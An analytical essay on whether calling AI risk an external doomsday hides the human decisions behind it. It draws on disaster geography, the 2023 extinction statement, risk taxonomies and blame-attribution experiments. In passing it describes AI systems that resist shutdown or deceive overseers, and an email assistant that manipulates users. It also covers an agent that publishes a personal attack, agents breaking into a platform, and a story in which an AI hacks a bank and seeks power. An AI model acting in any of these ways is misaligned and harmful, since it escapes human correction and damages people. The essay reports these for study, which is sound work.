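# Does describing AI risk as an external doomsday hide human responsibility?

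## What the criticism says and the terms it uses

Warnings of AI catastrophe are claims that advanced AI systems could kill most or all people, or take the future out of human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in a 2014 book, and in 2023 a group of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The subject was front-page news again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

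Some critics care less about how probable an AI catastrophe is than about how it is described. Philip Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real answer to such claims concerns their framing. These critics say the warnings treat a catastrophe as something approaching humanity, like an asteroid, when it would result from what companies and governments decide, what they fail to find out and their failure to act together. They object to external framing, which means describing an AI catastrophe as an event that happens to people, without naming anyone whose decisions bring it about.

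Critics tend to make three claims together. The hidden-causes claim is that describing AI risk as external conceals the human causes of a catastrophe. The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. The accountability claim is that the external framing makes it harder to get anyone to answer for what AI does. An October 2026 opinion piece for ITWeb, a South African technology site, makes all three. The writer objects that talk of an AI "gone rogue" turns a failure of design or oversight into a story about a machine. The writer also warns that an agenda centred on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could draw attention away from insecure products and surveillance, and that personifying language makes responsibility harder to locate.

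Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A warning can name every company involved and still draw press coverage away from a biased hiring tool. A writer can describe AI as fate without making anyone less interested in biased hiring. Accountability can also weaken without any talk of doomsday. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* gives the example of the small notice under ChatGPT that it can make mistakes, which shifts the work of checking to the user.

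### Catastrophic risk, present harms and responsible AI

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Writers on both sides blur the two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, while Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the extinction debate, moves from weapons to structural violence without marking the steps. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so it comes from a group with a stake in the quarrel.)

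The literature describes two main routes to extinction. One is accident or misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite an AI system for designing medicines, which researchers showed in 2022 could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend, and resists correction because it cannot reach its goals if people switch it off. External framing fits misalignment far better than misuse, because any account of misuse includes the person who misused the system.

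The present-harm approach starts from harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination by race or gender. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that ethical criticism should begin with the power of the large AI companies and with the communities that bear the damage. Responsible AI is a set of practices that give named people duties over a system. One such practice is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which somebody must compare and evaluate a system's risks to people's rights, with input from a wide range of people. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that develops tools for these assessments, set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp).

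In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev choose one text to represent each of three camps. A text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents those who fear extinction, one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars of present harms, and one by the investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want fewer limits on AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are the best-known scientists in the camp that fears extinction, and Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Emily Bender are prominent critics.

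The sorting exaggerates the distance between them, because many people hold both concerns. Müller and Spielkamp write that AlgorithmWatch takes both long-term and current risks seriously, but they object to making superintelligence the centre of policy. The ITWeb writer grants that future risks deserve investigation. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, uses the extinction warnings to raise a question about present harm, namely why private companies have such power in the first place.

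### Hidden human causes

Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) criticizes a change in how AI is described. Companies sell it as a suite of products and take credit for each new benchmark, but when the talk turns to hacking and other crimes, it is described as "a force of nature". In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Hiltzik writes that whatever people attribute to an AI system comes down at some level to human activity. He cites Rand Corporation researchers who examined three possible means of extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate) and found that each requires human action.

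Geographers have already had this argument about the word "natural". In 1756 Rousseau suggested to Voltaire that the crowding of Lisbon had added to the toll of the previous year's earthquake. The modern version dates from 1976, when Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published "Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters" in the journal *Nature*. They argued that a disaster requires both an extreme physical event and a vulnerable population, and that social conditions make the population vulnerable. Later writers therefore distinguish the hazard, such as an earthquake, from the disaster, which is what happens to people. Sapiens' *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think* says that buildings, not the shaking ground, kill people in an earthquake. PreventionWeb's short guide *Stop writing about Natural Disasters* adds that calling a disaster natural suggests people can do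 nothing to reduce it.

The geographer Neil Smith applied the idea to Hurricane Katrina in an essay for the SSRC (the US Social Science Research Council), soon after the storm flooded New Orleans in 2005. He accepted that the hurricane was real but traced the deaths to human decisions. By his account, the Bush administration had opened hundreds of square miles of protective wetland to development and had cut the budget of the army engineers' New Orleans district by 80 percent, which prevented work on pumps and levees. People with cars and credit cards got out of the city. The federal emergency agency sent a quarter of its available search teams to the region and nobody to the city until the storm had passed.

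Smith compared the effects of Hurricane Ivan, which struck both Florida and Cuba in September 2004. It killed 27 people in Florida but nobody in Cuba, where local communities and the state organise evacuation and transport beforehand. He also writes that most of the 23,000 people killed by a 1976 earthquake in Guatemala died in the days and weeks after the shock. Relief bypassed the poorest peasants, who came to call the event a "classquake". Smith concluded that describing disasters as natural was "ideological camouflage" for what people could have prevented.

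Smith's argument applies more strongly to AI in one respect, because people make the hazard itself. Unlike a hurricane, a misaligned system exists only if a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) chooses to train it. But the evidence is weaker. Smith could compare New Orleans with Cuba, while critics of AI have no two catastrophes to compare and must reason from much smaller failures. Smith's own case also has a gap. He makes it plausible that decisions shaped the deaths in New Orleans, but he only infers from how officials behaved that the word "natural" kept people from seeing those decisions, and many people, including Smith, saw them at once.

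Swoboda and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Several research groups might work carefully and separately, yet produce results that are dangerous only in combination. One could call this a human failing, but by that standard so is every harm from technology, if traced back far enough, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. A useful version of the hidden-causes claim has to identify a decision and who could have made it differently. Sometimes the human cause is a coordination failure instead of a single decision, and blaming one party would misdescribe it. In a coordination failure, each party acts on its own incentives and all end up worse off, as when every company in a race would prefer a slower pace but none dares to slow down alone.

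"People cause this" is also easily confused with "people control this". Hiltzik writes that the systems in recent hacking incidents remain under their handlers' control, and almost immediately adds that the handlers stopped paying attention. A person who starts a fire may be unable to put it out. The same confusion affects the reply that people can always step in. Steven Pinker's remedy for a doomsday computer is not to build one, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* relies on "natural checkpoints" at which researchers can reduce the risk. People who fear misalignment accept the checkpoints that come before such a system exists, and the call for a six-month pause was an attempt to use one. They doubt the later checkpoints because a system that plans better than its makers might prevent them from turning it off.

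The hidden-causes claim depends partly on whether warnings about AI name the people building it. Salon's own quotations differ on this. Coxon says companies are "gambling with our lives", which names who is to blame, while Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote of "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence" without saying who is causing the rise. Oldenburg and Papyshev contend that all three of their camps treat AI's path as predetermined, yet they also report that MIRI wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict regulation, which makes no sense unless people can still choose. Even the disaster metaphor need not hide human responsibility. A LessWrong post titled *AI as a natural disaster* puts the burden of proof on those who would bring a dangerous system into existence. The claim also depends on how readers respond to such warnings. The strongest support for it would be a finding that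 they go on to name fewer human causes or see less that anyone could do, and the strongest evidence against it would be a finding that they ask who is making the AI.

### Distraction from present harms

Lennard (2026) makes the usual distraction claim in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Nancy Jecker, in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, suspects that the press also contributes, because distant disaster makes good headlines. She does not ask anyone to ignore grave dangers, but she wants AI assessed as she says people already assess nuclear weapons and climate change, with today's risks included.

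Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first claims that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who favour self-regulation, corporate messages about the future, and legislators occupied with systems that do not yet exist. The second claims that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harm. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether the talk causes it and whether it would displace anything else. For example, funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation than alarm driving investment is that the success of ChatGPT drove both. They conclude that most of the claim lacks support, but concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator who cares about bias may prioritise cleaner training data, which might do little to prevent extinction.

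Müller and Spielkamp have a better argument, because it does not depend on newspapers. They object to longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future should dominate decisions. A longtermist who multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the generations who might otherwise live will always rank it above harm to people now alive. The objection is sound against anyone who reasons this way, but it does not apply to people who expect the catastrophe soon. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, and someone who believes that figure has reason to be alarmed without counting future generations. Müller and Spielkamp do dispute such figures, on the grounds that they are personal judgements and not observed frequencies.

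To support the distraction claim, a critic has to show that present harms get less attention, money or law than they would have without the warnings. Large budgets for extinction research do not show this, since the money might never have gone to work on discrimination. Against the claim, Swoboda and colleagues cite signs that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction became a public topic, but this evidence has a similar weakness, since interest might have grown faster without the warnings. Experiments avoid this problem by giving the warnings to only some people, but they measure opinions over minutes or days rather than budgets over years.

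### Weaker accountability

Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition. If a company unlawfully rejects a job applicant on the advice of an AI tool, for example, the company is the actor and a court is the forum. The company has to explain how it came to reject the applicant, and the court can order it to pay compensation. Regulators, auditors, the press and the people harmed can also serve as forums, but the penalties they can impose are weaker.

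External framing removes the actor who could be held to account. If "AI" did it, a court has nobody to summon, question or penalise. Osborne, the professor in Business Insider's *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says*, describes another route. He argues that companies posing as guardians against catastrophe are treated as national-security actors rather than as firms that sell a product, and that this "dilutes liability". In his version the company is still identifiable, but the forum is less willing to judge and penalise it.

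Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which nobody can any longer trace a decision to a person who answers for it. A dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm can be one. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink" and cites, as an example of the effect, OpenAI's account of its agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This stretches Davies's idea, because his sinks handle real decisions, which a superintelligence that does not exist cannot do. Talk about superintelligence can shield people from blame only if others accept it in place of an answer they would otherwise have demanded.

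Nguyen and colleagues offer the most systematic treatment. They coded 15 academic papers, reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, and derived 20 conditions under which, they argue, nobody can fill the actor's role unless the arrangement itself changes. One condition, which they call discursive insulation, consists of narratives that present AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond meaningful human control. This is very close to external framing. Their evidence suggests that it concerns mainly scholars, since they coded 27 passages about it in the papers and 4 in the interviews, compared with 18 and 38 for unclear or contested law. The counts measure how much material supports a condition, not how common it is, and the interviews came from a broader project that did not set out to probe every condition. Still, the pattern gives the accountability claim little support. The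 researchers also found too little evidence to link such narratives to any other condition. They kept a link only if at least three passages described one condition as producing or reinforcing another, and only two passages supported the one candidate, a link with the shifting of blame.

The paper then applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected its code, one OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on him, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The paper reports 17 of the 20 conditions in this case. It does not include discursive insulation, because it found no public sign of anyone arguing that the system was too complex to govern. Even without predictions of doom, nobody could be held responsible, because the licence disclaimed liability, the chain of suppliers was long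 and the operator was unknown.

The interviewees did complain about a related habit, treating AI as a person, which comes up in 13 passages in the interviews and 4 in the papers. Personification harms accountability by presenting the AI, which no court can fine, as the actor, whereas external framing leaves out the actor altogether. Both could appear in the same news story, so a test of the accountability claim has to distinguish them.

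Meeting that test requires evidence that a forum behaved differently because of the framing. For example, a regulator might have dropped a question, a court might have excused a company because the machine had acted alone, or the public might have blamed the company less after reading about an autonomous AI. It counts against the claim if a forum hears the same story and still questions and penalises the company, or if a warning of catastrophe ends in legal duties for named developers. A company that avoids accountability in a year full of doomsday talk proves little either way, because OpenClaw's operator avoided it for a week without any such talk.

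## The 2023 extinction statement and the comparison with asteroids

Anyone can read the warnings about AI to check whether they name the people who build it. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released in May 2023 with more than 350 signatures. Its single 22-word sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

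The 2023 statement is a very clear example of external framing because it names no one who acts. Its grammatical subject is an activity, "mitigating", and it doesn't say who should do it. It describes extinction as coming "from AI" without mentioning the companies that train and sell AI. It also calls mitigation a "global" priority without assigning it to any particular government.

The statement's two comparisons, nuclear war and pandemics, suggest different degrees of human responsibility. A nuclear war requires governments to build warheads and someone to order a launch. A pandemic usually requires only a virus that nobody made, although people's decisions strongly affect how far it spreads. Readers can therefore see AI either as a weapon with owners or as a germ. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes both comparisons. In it, Dan Hendrycks,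 the Center's director, said that people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, and recalled that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. But he also asked "the AI industry and governments around the world" to confront the danger, naming two kinds of actor that the statement itself omits.

The signatories included leaders of companies building AI, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signing presents them as witnesses to a danger they may also cause, but the press noticed their dual role. On the day the statement was released, Roose (2023) wrote in the New York Times, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that these leaders were in the unusual position of warning about a technology that many of them were "furiously racing to build".

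Hendrycks told Roose that the Center kept the text short to unite experts who disagree about the specific risks or the remedies. He said that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the related hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. These are respectable reasons, and they probably also explain why the statement doesn't say who would cause the extinction. Three chief executives would be unlikely to sign a statement that their companies might kill everyone. Altman also left out who would be responsible when he told the Senate that month what could happen "if this technology goes wrong", as though it might do so unaided. Yet he also supported licences for the makers of the largest models, which would be pointless if the makers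 had no influence on the outcome.

### Tegmark's asteroid

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had published the asteroid comparison a month earlier in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He imagines that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them see at least a 10 percent chance that it will wipe out humanity. One would expect a mission to deflect it, he argues. He then cites a survey in which, by his account, half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at least that high, and complains that the main responses have been denial, mockery and resignation.

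The asteroid comparison is meant to create urgency. Specialists report a serious chance of disaster and everybody else carries on as before, which is alarming wherever the danger comes from. But asteroids form naturally, whereas companies build and own AI systems and raise money to make them larger, and governments could stop those companies. The comparison also suggests the wrong remedy, since people can only deflect an asteroid or take shelter from it, when they could choose not to build AI at all. Tegmark himself wanted a pause in training, which has no equivalent for asteroids.

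Tegmark takes the comparison from *Don't Look Up*, which, as he notes, was a satire on the response to climate change. The film had therefore also replaced a hazard that people cause with one that they don't. People are still at fault in the film, because scientists have a workable plan that loses out to lobbyists, politicians and celebrity gossip. Geographers distinguish between a hazard and a disaster. The asteroid comparison leaves human responsibility for the disaster intact, because people could have acted and failed to, but it removes responsibility for the hazard. This would be accurate for an earthquake, but for AI it leaves out the companies that build it.

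Tegmark soon discusses the people who build AI. He heads each part of the essay with an excuse for inaction, and one of them, "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", makes sense only for something that countries race to build. He lists four precautions that people once recommended for powerful AI: don't teach it to write code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give the public a programming interface to it, and don't start an arms race. He writes that the industry has violated all four and has shown that it cannot regulate itself. He credits Altman and Hassabis with good intentions but points out that neither agreed to the six-month pause.

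By the end, Tegmark instead describes humanity as racing towards a cliff, with time still left to slow down. The cliff is a better comparison because it harms only those who go over it, although "a handful of companies" would be more accurate than "humanity". Tegmark returned to the asteroid in a later interview with TIME, choosing *Don't Look Up* as the best depiction of where things were heading, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence".

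### Four sources of catastrophe

In the same year as the 22-word statement, Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center also wrote a long account of the danger. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of catastrophe into four categories.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" begins with malicious use, where somebody sets out to do harm. It illustrates the motive with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. Such a group would be far better equipped with an AI system that helps amateurs design a pathogen. The second category is the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. The third, organisational risks, covers accidents inside AI developers, such as when a model leaks or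 managers overrule a safety team. The paper compares these to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after NASA had favoured its launch schedule over safety. The last category, rogue AIs, is the only one in which the system itself goes astray, by pursuing a flawed goal too well, drifting to a new one, or deceiving its overseers.

Hendrycks and colleagues label the causes of AI risk intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. Only "internal" refers to the machine, and the other three are human or institutional. People also contribute to the risk from rogue AIs. In a shorter web version, the Center for AI Safety blames developers who often put speed before safety, and warns that ambitious individuals and companies might deploy powerful systems with little supervision.

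In some passages, Hendrycks and colleagues come close to describing the AI race as a natural force that no one controls. They write that competitive environments "compel" actors to take risks that are in nobody's interest, and a reader could conclude that nobody is at fault. They also describe natural selection among AI systems and a "march of history" that keeps accelerating, without saying who is driving it. But their remedies assign responsibility to identifiable parties. They want developers held liable for damage their systems cause, and the web version adds internal auditors, a chief risk officer who takes part in decisions about training, and public control of general-purpose AI.

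Writing about present harms often leaves people out too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database that sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system made the decision that led to harm. *The AI risk repository* (2024) found that the literature behind the database consistently describes misuse as involving people who act on purpose, but generally presents unfair discrimination as something an AI system causes unintentionally. A sentence about bias can omit the people involved, such as the employer who bought the hiring tool and the firm that sold it untested, as easily as a sentence about extinction can.

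### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Seventeen days after the Center's statement, Critch and Russell (2023), two researchers at Berkeley, published *TASRA*, which classifies AI risks by who causes them. Stuart Russell had signed the statement. *TASRA* borrows a method from safety engineers, who start from a failure they want to prevent and ask a series of yes-or-no questions about how it could happen. The answers cover every possibility, so every failure fits somewhere in the scheme. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case is worth little by itself, since one could also sort all disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose accountability because it indicates where to look for new risks and what policy might do about them.

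The tree starts from any harm to a whole society caused by AI technology. Its first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the case counts as "diffusion of responsibility". The 2010 flash crash was a small example. Trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

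Critch and Russell's fictional example is much larger. Competing companies sell software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do most of their work. Firms that automate completely can undercut those that keep their staff, so eventually almost every firm automates or closes. Some of the automated firms, in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing, come to supply one another with everything they need, and auditors can no longer follow what they do. The change is gradual, and by the time people agree that the firms are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, society depends on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The harm comes from managers and companies responding to competition, with nobody who has the authority to stop them all at once, rather than from a machine that rebels or a villain who builds one.

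Where there is a unified creator, the tree classifies the harm by what that creator expected. If the creator did not expect a major effect on society, the harm is "bigger than expected", as when a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter and the collection leaks. If the creator expected a major effect but not a substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected". In one story of this type, an email assistant learns from which suggested replies its users send. They send more of them when they feel anxious, so it learns to make them anxious, and over several years a large part of the population becomes distrustful. Critch and Russell also discuss the usual worries about misalignment under this category, including systems that deceive their users or prevent them from switching the system off.

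The two remaining questions concern creators who saw the danger. The first is whether they meant harm. If they did not, the case is "wilful indifference". Critch and Russell imagine a firm whose automated testing finds that the firm gains customers by making them cause problems for each other. Some employees object and an outside auditor investigates, but the auditor cannot understand the system and finds no fault. If the creators did mean harm, the second question is whether they acted for a state, which separates criminal from state use of AI as a weapon.

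Every question in the scheme is about the creators, even when the danger is an AI system that escapes control. The scheme also doesn't separate present from future harm, and Critch and Russell count racism, misinformation and other injustice among the threats to humanity's ability to survive.

The companies whose heads signed the statement have said publicly that they expect a substantial risk. If one of them alone caused a catastrophe, it could therefore no longer count as "worse than expected" in Critch and Russell's tree. Unless the company had meant harm, the catastrophe would fall under "wilful indifference". The company would have some grounds to object, because the tree has no category for a developer who foresees a danger, tries seriously to prevent it and fails. Still, the warning would count against the company as evidence of what it knew, which would be odd if the purpose of such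 warnings were to hide who is responsible.

A company could instead try to avoid blame by appealing to diffusion of responsibility, arguing that several firms created the technology together. Critch and Russell answer that someone must then oversee how the firms interact. They want algorithms to be regulated much as food and drugs are, companies to report their use of computing power, and an institution to watch for harmful patterns that no single firm could prevent. In cases like these, the human failure is partly that nobody has set up such an institution.

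### Yudkowsky and Soares's condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, but the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the catastrophe conditional on someone building the technology. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that humanity "has the option of just not building superintelligence" and that what happens next is up to people.

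Yudkowsky and Soares also criticise AI companies directly. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line because they understood every component. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies have no comparable understanding of their systems. When a model misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare and never learns what went wrong. They compare the companies to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is the cause. They add that developers have an incentive to play down alarming evidence, even to themselves.

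They call for a halt to frontier AI development, backed by governments around the world, before any disaster occurs. They do not recommend the milder option of letting an international coalition build superintelligence carefully, although they concede that such a body might learn from its mistakes as NASA did. They also do not expect a smaller catastrophe to make people act more sensibly. They point out that governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses after COVID-19, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

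Their account gives people a great deal of control until a hostile superintelligence exists and almost none afterward, when humanity has "essentially already lost." A reader who remembers only the second half of the title, "Everyone Dies," will take it for a prophecy. The first half, "If Anyone Builds It," excuses no company, but it is weak as a way of assigning responsibility because it does not distinguish between companies. If a careful developer would kill everyone just as surely as a careless one, there is little reason to tell them apart, since both would have to be stopped.

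### The critics' reply

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio offered a reply to warnings like these in "Reframing AI Discourse" (2017), before any of the warnings appeared. They argued that the word "autonomy" misleads people. Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without someone directing each step. A person is autonomous in a much stronger sense that includes choosing what to do and being answerable for it. People who confuse the two senses imagine that machines have something like a human will, and then fear what the machines will do with it. Johnson and Verdicchio also criticized "sociotechnical blindness", their term for losing sight of the people involved at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system.

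The point about autonomy does little to weaken Tegmark's argument, because he expects extinction to come from a system that is competent without being evil or conscious. He asks whether someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would be reassured to hear that AI cannot have goals. The missile is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, but it is still dangerous. However, Tegmark leaves the missile's manufacturer and the person who fired it out of his question, which is a fair example of the blindness Johnson and Verdicchio had in mind.

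Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for something similar in texts from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. For each text, they asked what society it describes, who wins and loses there, what place science has, and whether AI's development is inevitable or leaves room for human choice. They used close reading rather than counts of words or passages, and their findings are interpretations supported by quotations. They call MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic" because it treats catastrophe as virtually certain without immediate and radical action. They see fatalism in Andreessen's confidence that free markets will bring prosperity. They find a version of it even in DAIR's text, which argues against inevitability but predicts that AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist.

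All three forecasts are conditional, so "fatalistic" is the wrong word. Oldenburg and Papyshev partly concede this when they write that each camp considers the future fixed if "left unchecked or unaltered by their prescribed interventions". Their stated aim was to investigate how the three groups construct AI's future as inevitable, so it is not very surprising that they found inevitability in all three. One text also cannot represent a whole camp. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), an interviewee who wants safeguards against superintelligence says it is "obviously not true" that people always build whatever promises profit and power. He treats the future as a human choice, and objects to "some tech bro in San Francisco" making that choice for his son.

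Their stronger point is that MIRI's single global "off-switch" leaves little for a court, a trade union or a local community to do. That is an incomplete picture of human agency, but it is a different fault from presenting AI as an external threat like an asteroid.

### What the short versions lose

The long texts discuss builders, incentives and the absence of regulators, and the short ones mostly do not, so the critics are right about the warnings most people see. The Center's sentence accuses nobody because the Center needed signatures from the people it would have accused. Brevity is not the cause, since Coxon accused the companies in only a handful of words.

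Two news reports on Tegmark's essay misread its asteroid comparison. Business Today (2023) reported that, according to Tegmark, many scientists have a workable plan to steer AI in a safer direction but nobody listens to them. IBTimes India also attributed to him the view that experts have wise plans for this. Tegmark had written that safety researchers had so far "failed to develop a trustworthy plan". The scientists with a workable plan are the ones in the film. Two reports are a small sample, but the mistake shifts the blame from companies building something that nobody knows how to make safe to a public that won't listen to a good plan.

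Specialists who expect a catastrophe do hold AI's builders responsible when asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks between them. For 18 of these, the average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further precautions. The threshold for a catastrophe was more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below extinction. Competition between developers and between states was among the five most severe risks.

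The experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at a median of four or five out of five for nearly every risk, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. Members of the public who would suffer the harm mostly got two or three. One participant wrote that assigning responsibility to them would misplace accountability, because they have no power to reduce the danger. However, Saeri and colleagues gave the experts a list of actors to rate, whereas someone who reads only the 22-word statement has to think of the actors unprompted.

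## Experiments on whom people blame when an AI causes harm

If the accountability claim is right, people will blame a company less after reading about an AI that acted by itself. Psychologists can test part of this by giving people a story in which an AI does damage and asking who caused it and who deserves the blame.

Researchers had already studied these questions in accidents that didn't involve AI. When a human act and a natural event both contribute to a harm, people tend to pick the human act as the cause if someone chose it freely and deliberately. If someone lights a fire in a dry forest and the wind spreads it, one would expect people to name the person and not the wind. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré described this habit, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two sets of later experiments that confirmed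 it. In 2008, Lagnado and Shelley Channon also found that people rate intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events.

This habit is a problem for the hidden-causes claim because it suggests that readers will find the human cause of a disaster if the story contains one. But external framing leaves that person out, so readers would have to supply the human cause themselves. AI also fits the older research badly because it is neither a person acting freely nor a natural force like a storm. People who think of an AI as a natural force will probably look past it to the user or the company, while people who think it made a choice may blame the AI and lose interest in the people behind it.

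### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado recruited paid British and American participants through the research website Prolific. In the basic version of their story, a user called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss, how well each could have foreseen it and how much blame each deserved. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

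The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI higher than Brown for causality (80.4 to 42.2), blame (78.4 to 45) and ability to foresee the outcome (67.9 to 38.1). Among their written explanations, 26 percent referred to intent or foreseeability, 20 percent to autonomy and 18 percent to rule-breaking.

Participants put most of the blame on the AI, which cannot pay compensation. This seems to be what the critics fear, but participants could rate only the AI, which had committed the crime, and Brown, who had made a harmless request. The story did not mention the company that built the AI.

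In the second study, with about 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided. When Brown explicitly told it to hack the bank, participants blamed him far more than the AI (87 to 47), even though the AI carried out the theft. By contrast, in an earlier experiment where one person told another to commit a harmful act, participants generally treated the person who carried it out as the cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as not free to refuse.

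When the AI chose the method itself, participants blamed it more than Brown, as in the first study. In the last version, the AI also chose the goal. Brown had only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, but the AI inferred that money would increase its influence and began seeking power. This version is the closest to what people who fear misalignment describe, yet participants rated Brown and the AI almost exactly as they had when the AI only picked an illegal way to follow a vague request. Just over 50 people read each version, so the study could have missed a small difference, but not one as large as the difference in ratings between an AI that follows orders and one that makes its own choice.

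The third study swapped the roles. The AI told Brown to make money quickly, and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision. They rated the AI's blame for its vague instruction at 26, about half of Brown's rating when he had given the instruction. People therefore judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same conduct, though one would expect the reverse if an AI in the story always drew blame away from humans.

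In another version, the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank, and participants still blamed him more than the AI, by 87 to 57. Only this version called the AI "rogue", a word that headlines also applied to OpenAI's agents in 2026. Participants blamed the AI much more in this version than when its instruction was vague, but the explicit order alone could easily explain the difference.

### Adding the developer

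Carro and Lagnado introduced the company that developed the AI in their fourth study, which had 159 participants in the final analysis. In one version, Brown ordered the hack. The company's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the company released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other version, the AI chose to hack the bank. The company had not properly tested the AI's security, and Brown had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping.

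The table gives the average ratings from the second and fourth studies, with causality first and blame second.

| What happened in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | not in the story |
| AI chooses the method | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | not in the story |
| AI chooses the goal and the method | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | not in the story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
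| AI chooses the method, developer tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

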